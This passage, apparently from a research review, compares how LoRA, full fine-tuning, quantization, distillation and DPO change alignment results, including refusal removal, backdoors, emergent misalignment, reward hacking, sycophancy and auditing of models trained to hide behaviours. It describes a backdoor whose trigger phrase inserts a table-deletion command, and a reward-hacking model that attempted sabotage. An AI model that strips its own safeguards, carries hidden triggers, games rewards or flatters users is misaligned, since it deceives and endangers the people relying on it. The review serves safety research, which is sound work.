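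By that standard, both studies trained the full models harder than the adapters, especially the study of reasoning models. This could explain some of the extra damage from full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the models after every pass, so their plots show the trade-off at several stages of training. But stopping early at a high learning rate may not give the same result as training at a lower one. Neither study ran a search like the one in TamperBench, where the difference between the methods nearly vanished.

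### Why LoRA might preserve other abilities

Both papers argue that refusal needs only a small change to the model and that full fine-tuning changes more than necessary. Mou and colleagues compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with the eight strongest of the original weight matrix. The highest cosine similarity between the two sets was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They argue that the LoRA update therefore responds to different inputs than the original weights do and interferes less with those weights. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, yet with SFT it changed the activations less on harmless requests and more on jailbreak prompts.

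The low similarity may come partly from how LoRA works. An update BA can respond only to the input directions in A. A starts out random, and random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to any fixed direction. The original matrix also responds to far more than eight directions, so an update can avoid the strongest ones and still interfere with others. Shuttleworth and colleagues even linked one kind of unfamiliar direction, the intruder dimensions in a fine-tuned matrix's outputs, to more forgetting. The training data also seems to matter, since LoRA adapters for finance and code overlapped more with the original weights than the safety adapter did.

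Xue and Mirzasoleiman give a mathematical argument based on a simple linear model that learns a new task after an old one. Let r be the adapter's rank, q the rank that the new task needs, and d the "intrinsic dimension" of the old ability, which is high when the ability depends on many directions about equally. If r is at least q, then apart from terms that become negligible,

loss on the old task ≤ C(r − q)/d

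where C is the loss of a model that has completely lost the old ability. If the rank is 3 higher than necessary and d is 118.5, the loss is at most about 2.5% of C. If d is only 15.5, the limit rises to 19%. An adapter should therefore do little damage if refusal needs few directions and reasoning depends on many.

In the same linear model, full fine-tuning completely destroys the old ability if training reaches the best possible solution for the new task and the data includes nothing to preserve it. Real safety training stops much earlier, so the theorem doesn't show how much a model would forget in a short, gentle full fine-tuning run.

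The argument also predicts that LoRA will work less well when the ability to be preserved is simpler. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, using instruction-following tasks instead of difficult reasoning problems, and LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. However, Mou and colleagues got good results from LoRA on four larger instruction-tuned models. The studies differ in model size, learning rate and tests of ability, and neither measured the intrinsic dimension of the abilities, so the theory is only a possible explanation.

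### Deleting a refusal direction

Researchers can also remove refusal without training. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations, and that deleting this direction makes models comply. Deleting one direction from a matrix's output is a rank-1 change to the matrix, the same rank as the smallest LoRA update. Unlike LoRA, this method has no learning rate or stopping point, but the result can still depend on how researchers estimate the direction.

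None of the nine attacks in TamperBench deletes a refusal direction, so its scores can't be used to compare deletion with fine-tuning. However, one of the hardened models it tests was trained with ReFAT, which simulates the deletion of refusal directions during training so that the model learns to refuse anyway. This training did not protect the model from fine-tuning. After malicious attacks, almost all of them fine-tuning, it refused roughly 10% of the time, about as rarely as the ordinary version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

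Fine-tuning can also make a model better at answering, because it trains the model on example answers. Deletion supplies no examples, so it is less likely to have this effect. Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from each of several models before and after harmful LoRA training. The base version of Mistral-7B went from four incoherent answers to none, and from five direct replies to nine. Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from three refusals to none, and from five direct replies to ten. Some of the rise in harmfulness after fine-tuning can therefore come from better answering, so comparing the two methods by harmfulness score alone could make fine-tuning seem better at removing refusal than it is.

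## Does training or storing a model at low precision change the result?

QLoRA rounds a model's weights before training, while someone who quantizes a finished model to run on cheaper hardware rounds them afterward. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the two orders generally produce different models.

Quantizing a finished model has undone some safety results, including the apparent removal of memorized text. The evidence on QLoRA is much weaker.

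### How rounding can erase a fine-tuning change

To quantize a model, software usually divides each weight matrix into small blocks and chooses a step size for each block. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe a simple rule for N bits:

step = (largest absolute weight in the block) / 2ᴺ⁻¹

Suppose the largest weight in a block is −0.8. At 4 bits, stored values are 0.8/8 = 0.1 apart, running from −0.8 to 0.7. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change is lost. But if it raises a weight from 0.34 to 0.36, the stored value goes from 0.3 to 0.4, a change five times as large as the one training made. At 8 bits, stored values are only 0.00625 apart, so the same two changes are stored as about 0.019 and 0.025 instead of 0.02.

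If the original weights are spread evenly between stored values 0.1 apart, a change of 0.02 moves about one weight in five to the next stored value. The loss is worse if the original weights are already at 4 bits. Every weight then starts exactly on a stored value, so with the same spacing, rounding removes every change smaller than 0.05.

QLoRA training doesn't round away the changes made by fine-tuning, because it keeps the adapter separate and at higher precision. Those changes can be lost when a researcher merges the adapter into the 4-bit weights and rounds the result, as a widely used Hugging Face library does. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B that they had trained to classify banking customers' questions. Merging and rounding cut its accuracy from 93.0% to 55.6%. Rounding often returned the weights to their original values.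 When they simulated the rounding throughout training, merging lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

Even merging at 16 bits can lose a small update. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, merged an adapter into Nemotron-3.5, a model with 120 billion parameters. At 16 bits, 66% of the update's norm (its overall size) disappeared, and the part that survived had a cosine similarity of only about 0.26 with the trained update. In a release that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, 93% of the norm disappeared, including everything in the 4-bit layers.

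They deliberately kept this update very small. The share of it that survived at 16 bits grew from 7% early in training to 38% at the end, so a model organism with a stronger update would probably lose less. Still, a researcher who tests a model with its adapter attached and then publishes the merged version may release a model that behaves differently from the one they tested.

### Training adapters on a 4-bit model

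The blog post *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* describes one person's attempt to reproduce emergent misalignment with QLoRA on a single 80 GB GPU. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with its frozen weights at 4 bits and kept the other main settings, including rank 32, from the original insecure-code recipe. They then asked each model 85 questions 25 times each, for a total of 2,125 answers per model.

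| Training data | Misaligned, share of answers | Answers in code |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 18% | 57% |
| Secure code | 12% | 54% |
| None (original model) | 3% | 0.3% |

The fine-tuned models had mostly learned to answer in code. For example, when asked how to make a quick buck, the insecure-code model wrote a web application. The judge, GPT-4o, often scored such programs as misaligned because they contained security flaws. After the author removed the code answers, the gap between the insecure and secure models largely disappeared, though the post gives no figures for this.

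The post suggests that quantization may have suppressed the misalignment. This is possible, but the author did not train the same adapter on an unquantized copy for comparison. Answering in code isn't a sign of quantization, since Drake and Eberstadt's fully fine-tuned version of this model often did the same. The post also suggests that LoRA may be unable to produce the misalignment. This is wrong, because the original result on this model came from LoRA, and Drake and Eberstadt reproduced it.

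About 900 of the insecure-code model's answers were not code, which should be enough to detect a 5% misalignment rate, so the lack of a 16-bit control is a bigger weakness than the sample size. The run shows that QLoRA with the original settings can fail to reproduce the effect, but without that control it does not establish that low precision caused the failure.

*Chasing Emergent Misalignment, Part 2*, a follow-up by the same author, dropped quantization and again found no misalignment, this time in 40 answers. But it also changed the model to Gemma 2 2B and the training data to bad medical advice, so comparing the two runs can't isolate the effect of precision. Forty answers are also too few to rule out a modest rate of misalignment. If 7% of the model's answers were misaligned, a sample of 40 would contain none about 5% of the time.

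The earlier 4-bit runs on insecure code also had no matching 16-bit run. These were a reader's runs on Llama 3.3 70B and Cundy's runs at the highest ranks.

In controlled comparisons of backdoors, *The Trigger in the Haystack* found that QLoRA installed a fixed-phrase backdoor as reliably as LoRA, but *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs* (Hussain, Alipour and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between precisions. In the second study, the researchers used rank-16 LoRA to train two 7-billion-parameter models to turn questions into database queries. In half of the training examples, a trigger phrase came before the question and a command to delete the table came after the query. They loaded the models at different precisions, either for training or for testing. The table shows how often the deletion command appeared in answers to 1,024 triggered questions.

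| Precision in training | Precision in testing | Llama-2 | Code Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 26.5% | 78.5% |
| 8-bit | Full | 36.5% | 31.3% |
| 4-bit | Full | 11.7% | 31.9% |
| Full | 8-bit | 27.8% | 76.5% |
| Full | 4-bit | 23.7% | 56.4% |

Training at 4 bits cut the backdoor's success rate by more than half in both models. In Llama-2, general damage to the model may explain the drop, because the overlap between its queries and the correct ones on clean inputs fell from 87.3% to 57.7%. But such damage can't explain the drop in Code Llama, where the overlap rose from 69.9% to 76.1%.

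The experiment is hard to apply to ordinary QLoRA. Hussain and colleagues tested the 4-bit-trained adapters on a full-precision model, so each adapter ran on slightly different weights from those it had trained with. Testing on the 4-bit model avoids this mismatch. The table also has only one training run for each training precision, and 8-bit training raised the success rate in one model but lowered it in the other.

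They also stopped after 200 steps, less than half a pass over the data, whereas *The Trigger in the Haystack* trained until the loss stopped improving. Low precision may slow backdoor learning without preventing it.

The drop when Code Llama ran at 4 bits is better established, since it also appeared with a second split of the data. But part of the drop may be unrelated to the trigger. In one test, Code Llama also produced the deletion command for about a third of clean questions at full precision and about a fifth at 4 bits.

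### Quantizing a finished model

The clearest reversals come from unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular material. Zhang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Models trained with methods designed to preserve their other knowledge retained on average 21% of what they were supposed to forget, but 83% after 4-bit quantization. In one case, the score for reproducing passages of the novels was 13.0 before quantization, 12.4 at 8 bits, and 75.6 at 4 bits, close to the 85.3 of a quantized model that had never unlearned anything.

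Unlearning usually uses a small learning rate to avoid damaging the model, so the weights move very little, and 4-bit rounding returns many of them to the values they would have had without unlearning. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the learning rate and updating only the parts of the model most relevant to the forgotten text. With the same unlearning objective, the model then scored 16.6 on reproducing passages before 4-bit quantization and 16.4 after. However, the quantized model scored only 35.5 on related knowledge it was supposed to keep, compared with 51.3 under the usual approach. The return of forgotten text therefore depends on how far training moved the weights as well as on the number of bits.

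It is unclear whether LoRA protects unlearning from quantization. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does, because adapters concentrate the change into larger updates. But the paper's fully fine-tuned models show no clear return of forgotten text. With one method, the score for reproducing the novels targeted for unlearning fell from 54.6 to 41.2 after 4-bit quantization.

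LoRA's advantage in that case was in preserving other knowledge, where its score fell only from 59.7 to 58.1, while the score under full fine-tuning fell from 60.1 to 50.2. With another method, the two ended at almost the same score (53.2 and 53.8). The LoRA runs also used learning rates of at least 10⁻⁴, while the paper describes 10⁻⁵ or less as typical for full fine-tuning, so any advantage could come from larger updates rather than low rank. *KUDA* (2026), which uses a different unlearning method, reports that forgetting mostly held at both 8 and 4 bits.

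Quantization can also weaken behaviour added by fine-tuning. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3 to adopt a conversational style, which raised its style score from 0.215 to 1.709 out of 2. Simple 8-bit quantization lowered the score to 1.081 without reducing the model's general ability. When they searched for step sizes that made the rounding more accurate, the score fell as low as 0.260, almost back to the original model's. DeepSeek released the original weights at 8 bits, so the most accurate rounding may have moved the fine-tuned weights back toward those values, as in the failed merges of 4-bit models. Choosing step sizes that preserved the direction of the fine-tuning change restored the style almost completely.

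Eight-bit quantization therefore doesn't always preserve a trained behaviour, even though it made little difference to unlearning or to the Llama-2 backdoor. A model organism could lose a subtle trained habit in the same way, and an auditor who tested only the quantized version might wrongly conclude that the training had failed.

Other implanted behaviours are more durable. Developers sometimes train a model with a fingerprint, a secret trigger and response that lets them prove the model is theirs. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that its fingerprints still worked after quantization. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) gave each trigger several acceptable responses. For one trigger, a response that had accounted for nearly 40% of detections disappeared after 4-bit quantization, while another rose to more than 40%. The fingerprint still worked, but a test that looked for only the first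 response would have missed it.

Refusal rates can also change, though the effect varies widely between models and 4-bit formats. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 quantized versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the quality of other answers stayed about the same or improved. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round. With Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format common on personal computers, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points, according to the judge model.

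"Quantized to 4 bits" is therefore too vague to describe an experiment. The cause of these differences is also uncertain. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.5. Rounding alone would not normally improve a model that much, so a difference in software or prompt format may have contributed. The activation direction associated with refusal hardly moved in any of the AWQ or GPTQ models Kadadekar examined (cosine similarities were above 0.97), so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

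Earlier studies also disagree about whether quantizing a finished model makes it less safe. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites some that found it weakened safety and another that found moderate quantization might make a model harder to jailbreak. It reports more consistent harm from quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding while the model learns.

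Researchers have also deliberately built models whose harmful behaviour appears only after quantization.

### Has precision alone reversed an alignment finding?

Storing a model at low precision has changed the results of unlearning experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested models that seemed to have forgotten a text, then rounded their weights and tested them again with no further training. Rounding alone enabled the models to reproduce much of the text.

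We don't know whether QLoRA can prevent emergent misalignment, or whether quantizing a misaligned model would make it behave normally again. None of the experiments described here trained the same adapters on 16-bit and 4-bit copies of one model, or measured a misaligned model before and after quantizing it. Quantizing could plausibly restore normal behavior after a weak fine-tune, since rounding tends to erase small changes, but rounding can also enlarge some of them.

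## Does it matter whether the model imitates, is ranked or is rewarded?

Different objectives can produce different behaviour from the same data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the open-weight model OLMo-3-7B. After SFT, the model abandoned a correct answer 12.5% of the time when a user objected to it. Further SFT on the better response from each of a large set of pairs raised this rate to 21.3%, while using DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 31.6%.

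The evidence on emergent misalignment is less direct. Studies that produced it with reinforcement learning used different models and data from those that used supervised fine-tuning, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the training objective.

### What each objective pushes up and down

SFT contains no examples of what to avoid, while DPO adds a rejected response to each prompt. For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it minimizes

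loss = −log σ( β [ log( P(y⁺|x) / P₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( P(y⁻|x) / P₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

P is the model in training and P₀ is the frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β scales the comparison. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2. Each step pushes log P(y⁺|x) up and log P(y⁻|x) down with equal weight, and this push weakens as the gap between them grows.

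DPO's loss depends only on how likely the preferred response is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three possible responses, where the data ranks the first above the second and leaves the third unranked. DPO's loss can reach zero with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8. If the model started at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the preferred response has become half as likely, while the unranked response has risen from 0.2 to 0.8. SFT on the first response would reach zero loss only at 1, 0 and 0.

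Objectives also differ in who writes the text. In SFT someone else does, so the model may learn from responses it would never have produced. In reinforcement learning the model does, and each update changes the log-probability of a response in proportion to

reward − average reward.

A behaviour that the model never tries can't earn a reward, so the starting model matters more than it does in SFT.

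Distillation can work either way. In off-policy distillation, the student reads the teacher's text and matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores the tokens that the student chose. The score for each token is

log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token).

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is +1.1 and training makes the token more likely. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the score is −1.6 and training makes it less likely. On-policy distillation is therefore much like reinforcement learning with a score for every token.

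| Training | Who writes the responses | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Someone else | The tokens of one response |
| DPO | Usually someone else | Which of two responses is better |
| Off-policy distillation | The teacher | The teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | The teacher's probability for each chosen token |
| Reinforcement learning | The model itself | Usually one score for the whole response |

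### Misalignment passed from teacher to student

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, from Carnegie Mellon University, compared SFT with both kinds of distillation. The researchers made 12 misaligned teachers from each of three models, training each teacher on harmful answers for one combination of subject and task, such as medical tutoring. Each student started from the original, aligned version of its teacher's model.

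For SFT and off-policy distillation, each teacher answered 240 harmless prompts five times. A judge model then removed any answer that scored below 60 out of 100 for alignment or coherence, so the students saw no openly harmful text. For on-policy distillation, the students answered the same prompts themselves. The researchers tried six learning rates for each kind of training and reported the best run.

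The table shows the share of answers that were misaligned and coherent, leaving out refusals, code and answers the judge failed to score. Each figure is an average over the 12 teachers.

| Model | Teacher | Student, SFT | Student, off-policy distillation | Student, on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
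| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

Students trained with SFT reached a little over half of their teachers' misalignment rate, while those trained with either kind of distillation reached nearly 80%. SFT and off-policy distillation used the same text, so the extra misalignment from off-policy distillation must have come from the teacher's probabilities for tokens it did not write.

To test whether on-policy distillation was only reinforcing the few bad answers that students wrote by chance, the researchers removed misaligned student answers before each update. This discarded 15% to 20% of the text, but the students became just as misaligned after three passes.

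SFT was the weakest channel with general prompts, but it was about equal to on-policy distillation when a test on Llama with four of the teachers used mathematics problems instead. The mathematics set had over six times as many examples per pass. Average misalignment fell from 57.6% to 25.6% with SFT, from 71.5% to 31.8% with off-policy distillation, and from 67.2% to 24.5% with on-policy distillation. The original model's rate was 6.7%.

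Distillation also allows the teacher and the text to come from different models. In one experiment with Qwen3-14B, a medical-tutoring teacher scored text from a model misaligned on sports summaries, and 51.7% of the student's answers were misaligned. When the same teacher scored its own text, the figure was 52.8%. When the sports-summary teacher scored the medical-tutoring model's text, the figure was 12.8%. The student's behaviour therefore depended much more on the teacher that supplied the probabilities than on the model that wrote the text.

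These results show that "trained on a teacher's outputs" is an incomplete description of an experiment. A laboratory that tested only SFT would underestimate how much misalignment the same filtered text can carry. But every student was a rank-32 LoRA fine-tune, so the experiment can't show whether the gap between objectives would be the same with full fine-tuning.

### Misbehaviour learned from rewards

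OpenAI's Wang and colleagues also caused emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers in a narrow field, and it became misaligned more broadly. No one had to write harmful responses for it to copy. However, their SFT experiments used GPT-4o, so the two sets of results differ in model as well as objective.

Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking is closer to an accident that could happen in ordinary training. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. Anthropic gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from its own production training. The model learned to cheat and became misaligned in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Anthropic rewarded the model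 for passing the tests, whereas OpenAI had rewarded the bad answers themselves.

Filtering out reward hacking may not be enough to prevent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* cites work on production training in which models trained only on the remaining episodes were still misaligned. This resembles the distillation results, where harmless-looking text also passed on a teacher's misalignment.

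Model organisms of reward hacking are often trained without rewards. Africa and Mani made theirs with SFT on about 1,000 examples of cheating. They then tried two forms of consistency training, one that trains the model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a cue that encourages misbehaviour, and another that trains it to keep its internal activations the same. These reduced reward hacking by 48.5 and 55.2 percentage points on average.

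The effect is large, but it applies to cheating that the models had copied. A model that discovers a trick through thousands of rewarded attempts may use it more selectively or in more situations. Africa and Mani's experiment included no such models, so it can't show whether the remedy would work on them.

### SFT and DPO on the same harmful data

A direct test of the objective would train two copies of a model on the same set of harmful answers, one by imitating them with SFT and the other by using them as the preferred responses in DPO. The rejected responses could be good answers to the same questions. Searches found no such experiment.

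The nearest substitute, *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), trained LoRA adapters with six objectives on harmless data from mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, then measured how often five jailbreaks got the models to comply with harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on mathematics, the jailbreaks succeeded 8.5% of the time after SFT and 9.1% after DPO, averaged over different amounts of training. That difference is well within the margin of error. The rate was 6.8% after ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT.

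Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the objective matters little in short runs but is important in longer ones, where SFT and DPO weaken safety most. Their averages only partly support this. On the mathematics dataset, the highest rate (11.5%) came from an objective they describe as protective, which penalizes departures from the original model. On the other three datasets, the six averages lie within 1.6 points of one another, and each has a margin of error of at least 1.7 points.

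DPO and ORPO also used unsafe answers as the rejected responses, which gave them explicit safety training that SFT did not have. ORPO's safety advantage could come from those examples or from learning the task less well. After training on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the problems, compared with 73.5% for inoculation. Inoculation was almost as safe, with jailbreaks working 9.3% of the time, against 8.7% for ORPO.

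Rejected examples may matter more for preventing misalignment. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) combined supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO in one loss, using misaligned answers as the rejected examples. This kept LoRA models aligned, but attempts with SFT alone, which uses no rejected examples, failed.

SFT can still repair a model after the harmful training has ended. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments, SFT on good answers brought misalignment close to zero in most cases, even when the good answers were for a different task from the harmful ones. Preventing misalignment during harmful training may be harder than reversing it later, which would explain why SFT was enough only to reverse it.

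### Does preference training make models sycophantic?

Many researchers blame sycophancy on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. If people like to hear that they are right, a model can earn a higher reward by agreeing with them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people and preference models often chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) builds on this evidence and proposes a correction to the training.

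In other early work, however, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions and that RLHF made little difference, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). Jerry Wei and colleagues also found sycophancy in large base models, and more of it after instruction tuning.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each training stage, using three tests covering factual questions, opinions and personal advice. In all nine model-test combinations, the score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points.

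The largest late increase came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores answers by checking them automatically. OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose by 2.2 points during DPO and then by 11.7 during this stage. A reward can therefore increase agreement with users even when no one rates the answers for how pleasant they are.

These comparisons follow real training pipelines, where the data changes along with the objective. The SFT stages had 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference stages, so SFT had more opportunity to shape the model. Yang and colleagues also point out that much of the SFT data was written by other language models that had been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy that appears during SFT could therefore be copied from models that learned it in preference training.

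### Two kinds of giving way

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families and measured two behaviours separately. The first is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model did this, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The second is abandoning an answer after the user objects. Base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training abandoned them more often.

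How often a model changes its answer also depends on how strongly it favored that answer at the start. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The right answer leads by log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1, so the model keeps it if a user's suggestion shifts this log ratio by 1.5 toward the wrong answer. The same shift changes the answer of a model that starts at 0.5 and 0.25, because its lead is only about 0.7.

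A fine-tuning method that makes a model more confident can therefore appear to reduce sycophancy without making the model less influenced by users. Yao and colleagues control for this by comparing questions on which the models were equally confident. Few comparisons of training methods do this.

### Comparing objectives on one set of pairs

Blank and colleagues provide the best evidence about the objective itself, because they trained all their models from the same SFT version of OLMo-3-7B on the same prompts and responses. They tested the models on 1,000 factual questions that all of them could answer. The table shows how often each model switched to a wrong answer when the user only objected, and when the user also named a wrong answer.

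| Further training | User objects | User names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| SFT on the preferred responses | 21.3% | 98.2% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 98.6% |
| SimPO, which drops DPO's frozen copy | 39.2% | 96.9% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 93.0% |

SFT produced less than half of DPO's increase, although its learning rate was five times as high, so a low learning rate probably doesn't explain the smaller effect. ORPO's high figure is harder to interpret because its learning rate was eight times DPO's. Three other preference objectives gave 32.4% to 44.5%, but two of them often left the model unable to give a readable answer.

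The difference disappears in the last column, where the model almost always gave in before any further training. This may help explain why Yang and colleagues saw DPO raise OLMo 3's score on factual questions by only 3.3 points. Their simulated users argued back with reasons and citations, which is stronger pressure than a bare objection.

Preference objectives don't always have a stronger effect than SFT. In Mou and colleagues' refusal experiments, DPO reduced unsafe answers less than SFT did.

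### Why DPO amplified sycophancy

In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Qwen3-32B gave way to objections 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. When Blank and colleagues trained a model with DPO on these pairs alone, it gave way 38.1% of the time, far more often than either Qwen model.

This makes sense if DPO trains the student on the difference between the two models' responses. SFT on the larger model's text pulls the student toward that model's behaviour, but DPO rewards moving further in the direction that separates the larger model from the smaller one. Reversing the labels, so that the smaller model's responses were preferred, cut the rate to 0.6%. The reversal also damaged the student's general knowledge, but the test included only questions the student could still answer.

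Whether DPO increases sycophancy depends on which models wrote the responses. Across 15 pairings of models, the log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. The same pattern appeared in Tülu 3, another open model. Its developers' own DPO stage reduced the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, but DPO with responses from the two Qwen models raised it to 27.0%.

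The sycophancy is hard to find in the text itself. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly backing down. According to a judge model, the preferred responses agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce the behaviour. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) similarly found that removing 30,000 pairs from the same data helped only slightly.

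### Sycophancy from twenty examples

Africa and Mani created their sycophantic model organisms very differently, using LoRA and SFT on about 20 examples, repeated ten times for most models. In every example, a user correctly works out the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms the result. The models learned to confirm answers in general, and also agreed with users who were wrong.

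Consistency training, which had reduced reward hacking, usually made these models more sycophantic. The answer-level version increased sycophancy by 10.0 points on average, and the activation-level version increased it by 18.8. The study's other five methods train the model on its own answers, which in most cases it also scores or checks. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs.

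Earlier work had found that the first two methods reduce sycophancy in ordinary chat models. Africa and Mani attribute the reversal to how the model answers without a misleading cue. An ordinary model usually answers correctly without one, so consistency training teaches it to keep doing so when the cue appears. Their organisms often gave sycophantic answers even without the cue, so the same training reinforced the sycophancy.

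The starting model also mattered. Averaged over methods, consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in organisms built from Llama base models, but changed it by only −0.2 points in those built from the instruction-tuned versions. A result from one kind of organism may therefore not apply to another, even if both were made with the same 20 examples.

Remedies that work on these organisms may not work on sycophancy from preference training, and vice versa. For example, deleting the 20 examples responsible for the organism's behavior would prevent it, but OLMo 3 stayed sycophantic after researchers removed tens of thousands of pairs. Blank and colleagues also needed at least 75,000 pairs to reach the full effect, and 10,000 raised the rate only from 12.5% to 14.3%.

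The experiments don't show that the objective alone causes this difference, because the data, the models and the strength of the sycophancy also differ. A fairer test would train one copy of a model with SFT and another with DPO so that both are equally sycophantic on the same questions, and then apply the same remedy to each.

None of these sycophancy studies compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data, and none compared all three of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data. Blank and colleagues compared SFT and DPO this way, but they measured reinforcement learning only as a later stage with its own data, during which OLMo 3's rate rose from 31.6% to 33.0%.

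## Do auditing results carry over to models trained another way?

Auditing results often fail to carry over to models trained another way, even when only the training data or the objective changes. In an alignment audit, someone searches a model for hidden behaviour without knowing what that behaviour is. Researchers test auditing methods on model organisms, which they have trained to have a particular hidden behaviour, so that they can check the auditor's answer. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an exercise in which three of four human teams found an objective that Samuel Marks and colleagues had hidden in a model.

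Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so for AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. Some tools that helped the agent with one group of models made it less successful with another.

### Auditing 56 models

The 56 Llama models in AuditBench play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some of their 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary answers, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, depend on context. Four models have each behaviour, one for each combination of training data (conversations or documents) and concealment training (SFT or KTO).

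The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In one setting it could only chat with the model under audit, and in 12 others it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if a judge model found the true behaviour among them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every setting 16 times on every model, for 11,648 audits in all. The tools were of three kinds:

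- Black-box tools work through text alone. The agent could write the first words of the model's answer (prefilling), have the model write the user's message, or have it continue raw text outside any conversation. A fourth tool supplied records of conversations from Petri, another auditing program.
- White-box tools read or change activations. Sparse autoencoders split activations into features with short descriptions. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words they favour, and activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations. Two more tools steered the model toward honesty or confession.
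- Scaffolded tools are versions of the first three black-box tools in which a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Scaffolded tools raised this to 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for writing user messages and 51.6% for prefilling. Without scaffolding, the same tools gave success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never used it. The success rates therefore depend on how well this agent used each tool as well as how much the tool could reveal.

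### Documents and conversations

The training documents described fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, while the conversations demonstrated it directly. The table compares the two groups of models, with white-box figures averaged over five tools.

| Setting | Trained on documents | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone, models trained with SFT not to confess | 40.2% | About 34% |
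| White-box tools, same models | 46.9% | About 34% |
| White-box tools compared with chat alone, models trained with KTO not to confess | 3.5 points lower | 3.8 points lower |
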